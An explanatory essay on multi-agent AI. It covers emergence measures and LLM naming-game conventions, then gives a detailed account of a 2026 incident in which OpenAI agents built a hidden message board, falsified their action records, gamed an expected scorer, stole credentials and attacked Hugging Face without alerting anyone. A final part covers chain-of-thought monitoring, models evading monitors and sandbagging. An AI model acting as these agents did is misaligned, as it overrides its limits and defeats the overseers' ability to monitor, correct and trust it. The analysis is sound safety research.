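The position paper *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, October 2026) argues that AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. Claims of emergence could then be tested and rejected. For example, agents that always do exactly the same thing would fail the test, however many there are, because they provide only redundant information.

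A single language model can also meet the standard. Riedl and Rosas discuss research that found that synergy between a model's components was highest in its middle layers. Removing the most synergistic components harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. Meeting the standard therefore does not show that a group differs in kind from a single model.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which group signal to use or how far ahead to predict. If the web shop's supervisor records how many of the two agents are working each hour, the signal is always two. Because it never varies, $S$ is zero, although the agents behave exactly as before. Riedl and Rosas recommend making these choices on theoretical grounds and testing alternatives. They also note that the full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources, so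 studies of larger groups often examine pairs or triplets instead.

The definition of redundancy can change the result even when the probabilities are known exactly. Suppose a payment fails only when the bank is slow and the server is busy, and each of these happens independently half the time. Together the two facts give 0.811 bits about whether the payment fails, and each alone gives 0.311. A common definition, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts:

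$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

This makes redundancy 0.311 bits and synergy 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas work through the same case with a different definition, which counts as synergy only what someone could disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either fact by itself. By that definition, synergy is 0.311 bits.

Rearranging the equations shows how the choice affects the answer:

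$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \text{Red}$$

In this two-source formula, a higher redundancy value therefore gives a higher synergy value. Riedl's study calls minimum mutual information conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but that overestimate also makes synergy look larger.

This can make the test on pairs of agents find synergy between unrelated agents. Suppose two agents never interact and each repeats its own high or low guess. Their current guesses give 2 bits about their next guesses, 1 bit from each agent. Minimum mutual information sets redundancy at 1 bit, so synergy is $2 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 1$ bit. The definition in Riedl's main analysis gives the same answer. A shuffled control can expose this error only if it preserves each agent's own habits. According to the main text, the time shuffle does preserve them, but the appendix describes rearranging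 short blocks of rounds for all agents together, which would break up longer habits. The pair results therefore need more caution than the low $p$-values suggest.

Even when synergy is real, measuring it doesn't identify its cause. The web shop's two agents might coordinate with each other, or a scheduling program might assign them matching jobs on some days and different ones on others. The logs and $S$ would be the same in both cases. To find the cause, researchers have to change something, as Riedl did when he assigned prompts at random.

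### How groups settle on a name

Another way to look for group-level structure is to give a population several equally good options and see which one it adopts. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used a naming game to do this. The standard population had 24 agents, all running the same model. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention a wider population.

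Nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group, yet every population came to use a single letter. Populations of three of the four models did so by about the fifteenth round, while those of Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

To study bias, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. They first tested individual agents with no memory of earlier games, then ran 40 populations of each model. They also tested how many committed agents it took to overturn an established choice by always using the other letter.

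| Model | Lone agents choosing M | Populations settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Lone agents showed no statistically significant preference, but all 80 populations of the two Llama 3 models settled on M. Claude's 26 to 14 split is less convincing, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The bias also depended on the letters. When Llama 3 populations chose between F and J, 24 of 40 settled on F, which could easily happen by chance.

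### Where the group's bias comes from

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 through its agents' first three choices. After a match, an agent almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. The first two choices were evenly split overall, but on the third, agents chose M 56.3% of the time.

The bias appeared because agents treated the two letters differently in equivalent situations. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45.1% of the time. As more agents used M, others succeeded with it more often and kept using it.

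An agent tested alone therefore shows the bias when given the right history, and lacks it only when its memory is empty. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), a follow-up, replaced the live models with recorded rules for how agents choose after each history, and reports that this closely reproduced the original dynamics. Much of the group's behavior evidently follows from how individual agents respond to their histories, without a separate group-level cause.

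But it would be hard to predict the outcome from those responses without simulating the group. In Llama 3.1 populations, the average response across all histories possible after the first interaction slightly favors Q, but every population ended up using M. The outcome depends on which histories agents actually encounter, and that depends on what the other agents do.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg criticized the original study, arguing that agents reach agreement trivially because they keep a word that has worked, and that the models may recognize the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues, who ran that study, answer that keeping the first successful word can hold back wider agreement, because different pairs succeed with different words.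 When they asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. Knowing that coordination games tend to end in agreement also wouldn't explain why Llama 3.1 populations switched from an established Q to M without any committed agents.

These replies make it unlikely that the models were only acting out a remembered result. Training data could still have played a smaller role by teaching the models to repeat a successful choice. The team accepts this possibility and considers it a natural inference from the prompt.

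### Tipping points

The number of committed agents needed to change a convention varied widely. The often-quoted figure of 2% comes from one committed agent in a population of 48, all running Llama 3, and applies only to a group that was using its less favored letter. These agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and the researchers ran this test only three times. With Llama 2, overturning the convention M took 16 committed agents out of 24, which is a majority.

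Later research also found this variation between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate a tipping point for seven. None of the seven fell within the 21% to 25% range that the study gives for people. In one run, six committed agents out of 24 completely replaced an established convention after 162 interactions. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold measured in people or in one model will hold for another model.

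### New group properties and new abilities

Only a group can reach a convention, since a single agent has nobody to agree with. This ability can be useful, for example when agents need a common name for a new kind of fault. But the naming game doesn't involve a difficult problem, and a developer could produce the same agreement by writing the name in every agent's prompt.

Hemmatian and colleagues define coordination as aligning on a common or a complementary choice. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, which helps them in the naming game, where they need a common choice. It hurts them in the guessing game, where they need complementary choices, because it makes the total swing from too high to too low. Success at one kind of coordination is therefore weak evidence of success at the other.

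The measure $S$ also treats the two kinds differently. Once every agent in a naming game always says M, the group's choice no longer varies, so its mutual information with anything is zero and so is $S$. An established convention can therefore be the clearest group-level pattern in an experiment and still show no synergy by this measure. To detect the convention, a researcher has to run many populations and compare their choices with those of agents tested alone.

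## The July 2026 message board of 1,200 OpenAI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found their own way to communicate. In less than a week, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In studies of agent groups, researchers usually decide which agents can meet and what they can tell each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the OpenAI agents worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

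### A place to write

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent is given a program and a named flaw in it, and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of hidden data called the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in its own closed environment. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks, the named flaw can't be used to reach the flag, which the test's developers did not intend. Agents given these tasks kept looking for another way to pass.

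All of them could install software from one internal store. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that it could create folders in the store's cache and that other agents could see their names. It used a folder name to ask for help:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

"No consumer" means no other part of the program uses the faulty code's output. The "zz" became standard, probably because the agents' usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order and so showed these messages first. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

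The board was a shared written memory that nobody had designed, with no access rules or reliable record of who wrote what. The agents' environments sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

### The check that did not exist

Within hours, agents had found and confirmed a general way to work out the flag for any task without using the named flaw. But under the instructions, only the named flaw counted. The agents also concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in any other way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

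Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected. This accounted for most activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began, and the attack grew out of it. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the scorer would find the flag in their records. Some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

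The belief was a reasonable guess, but the agents had little chance to correct it. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent that passed with a forbidden flag could not return and tell the others. Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine the final submissions, so it is possible that some agents passed this way without the others finding out. Agreement on the board was also weak evidence for the belief, because most of the agents were copies of one model and relied on the same paper. Hundreds of them could repeat the same mistake without any of them checking it.

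### A successor with a larger budget

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, PHASEONE10841. The newcomer had a much larger remaining budget, so it could do far more work before it had to stop. The report calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name.

The newcomer asked for the founder's full notes. The founder reasoned that an agent with so much budget left could take over the research, and sent a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer learned from the notes that one line of inquiry was already complete. But the founder also passed on the false belief that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags.

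The successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 but only about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. These figures suggest that several agents were coordinating the work, although Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes a sprawling hierarchy with a new boss.

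The attack on Hugging Face followed a suggestion by the founder, not the successor, to look for login credentials that would open a restricted dataset there. On July 10, an agent called 38148c found working credentials and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent gained access to data on the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 gained deeper access and began assigning others to separate "lanes" of the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

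### Holds, vetoes and signatures

As the board grew, agents added conventions for using it. The counts below cover the period up to July 13, and one message can be counted in several rows.

| Convention | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted messages | Address a particular agent | 24,778 |
| Mailboxes | Keep an agent's messages in its own folder | 19,504 |
| Shared files | Pass on code and notes, split across many entries | 5,161 |
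| Coordination messages | Assign work, announce plans, pause or veto an action | 3,810 |
| Signed messages | Prove which agent wrote a message | 429 |

The figures are approximate because they depend on text patterns written mostly by AI analysts. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the figures substantially undercount targeted messages.

Mailboxes show how such a convention could spread. The first clear example, on July 9, never received a message. About five hours later, another agent set up a mailbox, apparently independently, because the top-level message list had become too long. Other agents began to use it, and a later agent explicitly copied the convention from a mailbox it had inspected.

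Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and "owner" for the agent in charge of a shared resource. In one team, agent B owned a file that only it was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

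The rules did not always work. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. Another found its work overwritten despite its HOLD. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had confused two names and posted as someone else, which set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking their signatures. Even so, one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

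A veto could also stop an agent from doing something it considered wrong. One agent had access to someone's email credentials and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, but 38148c, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The first agent did not send it.

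Some agents treated the board as an authority, although its members were breaking the rules of the test. Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

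Some experiments could help the group but required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent might disable the program it was supposed to examine, to see whether a modified copy would replace it. If the test failed, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. The successor appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left.

One recruit, KAM1196A, promised to run such a test and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and that the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but decided in its reasoning to go ahead. After others pressed it, an agent with a very large budget left also agreed to end its run early for an experiment: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

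Because of their false belief, the agents underestimated what they were sacrificing. A poisoned agent thought it had almost no chance of passing, but if Wijk and colleagues are right about the scorer, it already had an answer that would have passed.

At least one agent put its own task ahead of the group. After proposing a series of risky experiments, it prepared its own experiment but removed it minutes before submitting, having decided that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. But Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. The agents' training may partly explain this. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and OpenAI's technical report says that it trained the main model for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other capabilities.

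### Could one long-lived agent have done it?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents using the board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it were very long-lived. Agents built altered versions of many of the test programs, gathered information about how scoring worked, and developed tools to falsify parts of their own records. They also maintained shared tools for accessing the internet and monitoring resets.

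There is a good argument that one agent could not have obtained some of the scoring information, because an agent cannot observe what happens after its run ends. It can, however, leave behind a program that reports to other agents. This requires only two agents, rather than 1,200, and a store that outlasts the first agent. A developer who ran agents one after another, with a notebook that each could read, would give every new agent the same opportunity.

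The evidence for the other milestones is weaker. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further experiments to tell how hard some of them were, and that they can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them. During the study period, the agents never found the general way past the scorer that they were looking for.

Most importantly, there was no comparison of agents with a board, agents without one, and a single agent that kept its own notes, all using the same amount of compute. The board's members probably used billions of tokens in total, since there were more than a thousand transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. The agents that never joined the board, which were most of the tens of thousands in the same experiments, would be a poor control group. Agents usually found the board because their tasks were impossible, and the investigation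 covered only those that took part. Wijk and colleagues could not have run the comparison on the main model, because OpenAI had already withdrawn it from use.

Several decisive steps also came from individual agents. Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent suggested the general method for working out flags. Agent 38148c found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's data. The board's clearest contribution was to spread such discoveries to hundreds of other agents within hours.

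### One model and several boards

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest the agents could fill the gaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

It may also help explain why boards kept appearing. According to OpenAI, an agent in training left the first known note on May 12, asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. On July 4, heavy use by agents made the software store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, restricted what agents could do with it and, on July 6, switched to a new copy, which it says erased all the messages. Testing resumed on July 7. By the next afternoon agents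 had started another board, and about five hours later the founder set up the one most of them came to use.

The founder did not know about that afternoon's board, and in its reasoning it treats using folder names as a new idea. Copies of a model in the same situation could easily arrive at the same idea separately. But OpenAI also reports that the agents behind the new boards had trained while an earlier board was in use. Training may have stored the habit in their weights, and deleting the messages would not remove it. Neither report includes a test of these two explanations, and both could be true.

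On July 19, agents running another internal model found keys and code that earlier participants had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought. Many transcripts were longer than one million tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read.

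They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed groups of further agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided for free. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to understand, and often did not highlight the most important findings.

Some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. An analyst who reported on this did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might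 have exaggerated the problem, partly because the board had approved the action.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch any analyst lying, but they can't rule out that some misled them. They also worry that reading the transcripts could have encouraged the analysts to side with the agents. They tried to check the analysts' work by hand but often had to rely on it. They still say an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

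Checking was difficult because the messages were full of abbreviations and references to earlier work. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. To interpret a message, they had to find the agent that wrote it and see what that agent was doing at the time. They also looked at how other agents reacted. This became practical only when they had nearly all the transcripts. On their second visit they had about 285, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

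On the last visit, an AI analyst tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their writers. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely or certain source for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample is a little small for that claim, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%. They also estimate that, because of gaps in individual transcripts, they have only a bit over 90% of the activity.

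In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents deliberately falsified the record of a command or its result. The cases investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to notice. An earlier search for deception had missed these cases, and the later search still missed some, including one by the board's founder.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its own report the same day, August 26. It has 37 pages and the outside report has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covers a longer period, from the first notes in May to the company's response in late July, and focuses on the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues focus on cooperation and reasoning, mostly between July 7 and 13, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents, the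 later attacks on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response.

The reports agree on the main sequence of events and the leading role of the internal research model, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation, supplied the data for it and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators took no payment apart from the free model use. They say they noted anything important to their conclusions that OpenAI withheld. They also acknowledge that some drafting and editing decisions were influenced by their wish to keep companies willing to share such information, but they stand by their findings.

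The two accounts differ most on motive. OpenAI describes the attack as a byproduct of agents trying to solve their tasks, and says the agents expected Hugging Face to have relevant models, datasets and solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, AI analysts found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent could want other agents' records either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions. The evidence that agents were strongly interested in the scorer is therefore better than the evidence for an exact ranking of their motives.

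Only OpenAI's report explains what its staff knew beforehand. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When OpenAI replaced the store in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents' communication mattered. The alert that led OpenAI to the July agents came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It was triggered by unusual account activity rather than anything the agents had written.

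## When people cannot follow what agents say to each other

The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face wrote in heavily abbreviated English. Most of their messages and reasoning survived, so investigators could later work out what had happened, but nobody at OpenAI acted on the messages in time to prevent the attack. What people lose when they can't follow a group of agents depends on why they wanted to read the messages.

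### Four uses for a readable message

Imagine a hospital that manages its supplies with four agents. One counts stock, one forecasts demand, one places orders and one divides deliveries among the wards. The kidney ward normally uses 40 dialysis filters a day. After a late delivery, nurses ration them to 20 a day. The forecasting agent mistakes the rationing for lower demand and tells the ordering agent to cut the weekly order from 280 filters to 140. When the nurses go back to using 40 a day, the next weekly delivery lasts only three and a half days.

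If the message is in English, a supply manager who knows about the rationing can notice the harm early and stop the order. After a shortage, the message also helps people find the cause, because it shows that the forecast was wrong and the supplier was not at fault.

It also helps assign responsibility. The forecasting and ordering agents may come from different companies, and the hospital needs to know whether one gave bad advice or the other ignored good advice. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability. Finally, the manager has to correct the group. Correcting the forecast alone may not be enough, because the agent that divides deliveries may have received the same false claim and reduced the ward's share.

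The three obstacles to following a group (too many messages, an unfamiliar code, and internal states in place of language) affect these uses differently.

| Obstacle | Noticing harm early | Finding the cause | Assigning responsibility | Correcting the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many messages | Usually fails | Works, but slowly | Works if the sender's name is reliable | Works for the copies that people find |
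| Unfamiliar code | Fails until someone decodes it | Possible if the log also shows situations and actions | Open to dispute, because the meaning is uncertain | Hard without knowing the code |
| Internal states | Fails without a reliable translation | Possible only if software saved them | The sender may be clear, but not what it conveyed | People can delete a message but not easily edit it |

If the hospital's agents send 10,000 English messages a day, the manager will probably miss the one about filters. A search for "filter" would find it in seconds, but nobody knows to search for it until after the shortage.

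Suppose the agents have instead learned to write "F 4 4". An investigator can find the days when that signal appeared and check what the agents did next, but this takes time and many examples. The two companies could also disagree about whether the signal was a forecast or an instruction, and so about whose agent made the decision.

If the agents send KV caches, the hospital first has to store them. The 32-layer model described earlier uses 131,000 bytes per position, so a cache of 1,000 positions takes up 131 megabytes, and 10,000 such caches a day take up 1.3 terabytes. The same number of thousand-token text messages takes up about 45 megabytes. A saved cache is also hard to use once the hospital has replaced the model that produced it, and Liu lists difficulty with versions among the drawbacks of latent channels. To correct the group, the manager could clear the caches and restart the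 agents from the stock records, but this would remove everything else the agents had worked out along with the false belief.

### Why text can be a safeguard

The argument that agents should keep communicating in text grew out of an argument about single models. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations recommend automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehavior.

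They give two reasons why this can work. First, a model has to write down its reasoning for hard tasks. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through the layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes a token and reads it again. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't need to. Monitors can use this habit, but models could lose it.

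Latent communication also lets agents reason at length without writing text. Leading models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. If an agent with 100 layers fed its last hidden state back into itself 80 times, its reasoning could pass through 8,000 layers in sequence before it wrote a word. It could then pass the result to the next agent as a KV cache, and that agent could do the same.

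Korbak and colleagues report that monitoring models' written reasoning has already been useful, but they describe monitorability as fragile. Models that exploit flaws in their tests often write phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and reading it has also helped developers notice faulty tests. But training that rewards only results could move the text away from English, as it did for the Facebook negotiation agents. Training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning could teach a model to leave out what matters, and new architectures could remove the need for text. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to agree on standard measures of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

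This argument only partly applies to messages between agents. Developers can leave a chain of thought free of rewards and penalties, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But a message to another agent is part of the model's behavior, which developers often have to judge. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that reasoning increasingly blends with communication with people, other AIs and tools, and that many of these interactions need supervision. This blurs the line OpenAI has tried to maintain between unsupervised reasoning and supervised behavior.

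A message is therefore weaker evidence of what its sender intends than a private chain of thought, but better evidence of what the receiver learned. If text is the only channel, the message contains everything the ordering agent gets from the forecasting agent, although its wording may influence the ordering agent in ways a reader doesn't notice.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this safeguard had weakened in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor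 how AI thinks* reports that the model's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. But if those flags came partly from monitors that read the chain of thought, fewer flags could also mean that the monitors detected less of the misbehavior. OpenAI bases its alignment claim on other evaluations too.

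Part of the cause may be that models are becoming more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), an OpenAI team that includes Pachocki, measured how well models reason without writing anything and how well they control what they write. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The team calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

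Astra's architecture also drew criticism. Part of the model is a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same block of layers several times without writing them out (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). Studies have found that looping can match a standard model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

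Several critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct the July attack.

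The July incident is good evidence that readable text helps people find causes, but much weaker evidence that it gives early warning, because OpenAI had signs of the agents' message boards weeks before the attack and did not recognize their importance. It is easier to estimate how much text slows a group down. In the tests of LatentMAS, a text team was nearly as accurate as a latent one but took about four times as long. That delay would hardly matter to a hospital that orders filters once a week, but it may be too long for a group that has to respond to a cyberattack within seconds.

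### When readable text misleads

One objection is that people may trust a false message because they can read it. The forecasting agent could write "demand has fallen" when it cut the order to meet a savings target. The Facebook agents bluffed in English, and in July agents falsified records of their own commands. Korbak and colleagues accept that harmless-looking reasoning doesn't show that a model is safe, and warn against a false sense of safety.

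The size of the problem depends on how much a monitor misses. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of tasks involve a harmful message, and the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of them and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a task without an alarm is harmful is then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{h(1-c)}{h(1-c) + (1-h)}$$

If 1% of tasks are harmful and the monitor catches 80% of them, about 0.2% of all tasks are harmful and go uncaught. If the agents become better at hiding and the monitor catches only 10%, that share rises to about 0.9%, close to the 1% that would go uncaught with no monitor. The supervisor may not notice the change, because the monitor raises fewer alarms both when it misses more harmful tasks and when agents behave better.

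Silence is therefore not proof of safety, but text is still worth keeping because even a false message contains a claim that someone can check. The manager can compare "demand has fallen" with the ward's records and see that it is wrong. An unreadable cache may contain the same falsehood, but the manager cannot check it. Text also helps people catch honest mistakes, like the forecasting error in the hospital, because agents have no reason to hide them.

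### Organizations that nobody fully understands

Another objection is that people could rely on agents they can't fully follow, as they already rely on each other. No hospital director follows every conversation among the staff, and nobody fully understands a large company. People depend on what others know even when they use a single word. Xie and Alanwar describe the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech but still uses "elm" correctly, because experts in the community can tell them apart.

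But in Putnam's example, somebody knows the difference. If a director doubts a forecast, she can ask the person who made it, consult another expert or have an auditor read the correspondence. With a learned code, there may be no human expert to ask. Other agents could explain it, but if they are copies of the same model, they may all make the same mistake. In July, hundreds of agents repeated the same unverified belief about the scorer.

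The objection does show that it would be unreasonable to require one person to understand everything a group says. A more practical requirement is that people can examine any exchange when they have a reason to, without having to trust the agents that took part in it. Human organizations often fail to meet this requirement too, and when they do, investigators have the same difficulty establishing what went wrong.

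### Checking outcomes instead

A hospital could also ignore the messages and count the filters on the shelf. Outcome checks like this work well when results appear quickly, are easy to measure and can be reversed. They also catch errors that no message would reveal, such as a broken counter. But a count can't show a shortage until stock is low, or whether the forecast, the order or the supplier caused it.

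Agents can also interfere with the check. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the July incident, compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it. The agents had already found the answers, and checking the answers alone would not have revealed how they got them.

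In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to monitor OpenAI's o3-mini for cheating on coding tasks. Monitoring could be far more effective when the monitor read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. The experiment involved a single model's private reasoning, and messages between agents might reveal less. The result still counts against replacing readable text with outcome checks where developers can have both.

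If a developer penalizes agents whenever a monitor flags a message, training may favor messages that the monitor doesn't flag. In the hospital, correcting the forecast and the cause of the error would be safer than rewarding the forecasting agent for writing more reassuring notes.

### Text for decisions, latent signals for the rest

One compromise is to let agents exchange internal states while they work and require text when they decide something. Liu considers latent messages most suitable when agents depend closely on each other, users don't need to see the message, the models can share internal states, and speed matters. The stock and forecasting agents might meet these conditions, but the forecasting and ordering agents probably would not if they come from different companies. Xie and Alanwar use research on human language to argue for a similar division. They argue that language belongs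 at a model's boundary and not in its internal representation, but that a model is harder to audit when it doesn't use language internally.

But the important mistake may happen before the agents have to use text. If the stock and forecasting agents together conclude that demand has halved, their written order may include the conclusion but not the evidence. It may also include a reason that played no part in the decision.

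An experimenter could test this remedy by keeping the written note the same and changing the latent message that comes with it. If the order changes, the note leaves out part of the basis for the decision. The hospital could also plant known errors and compare how many its staff catch from the decision notes alone with how many they catch from a full text exchange. The compromise works if the difference is small.

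### Translators

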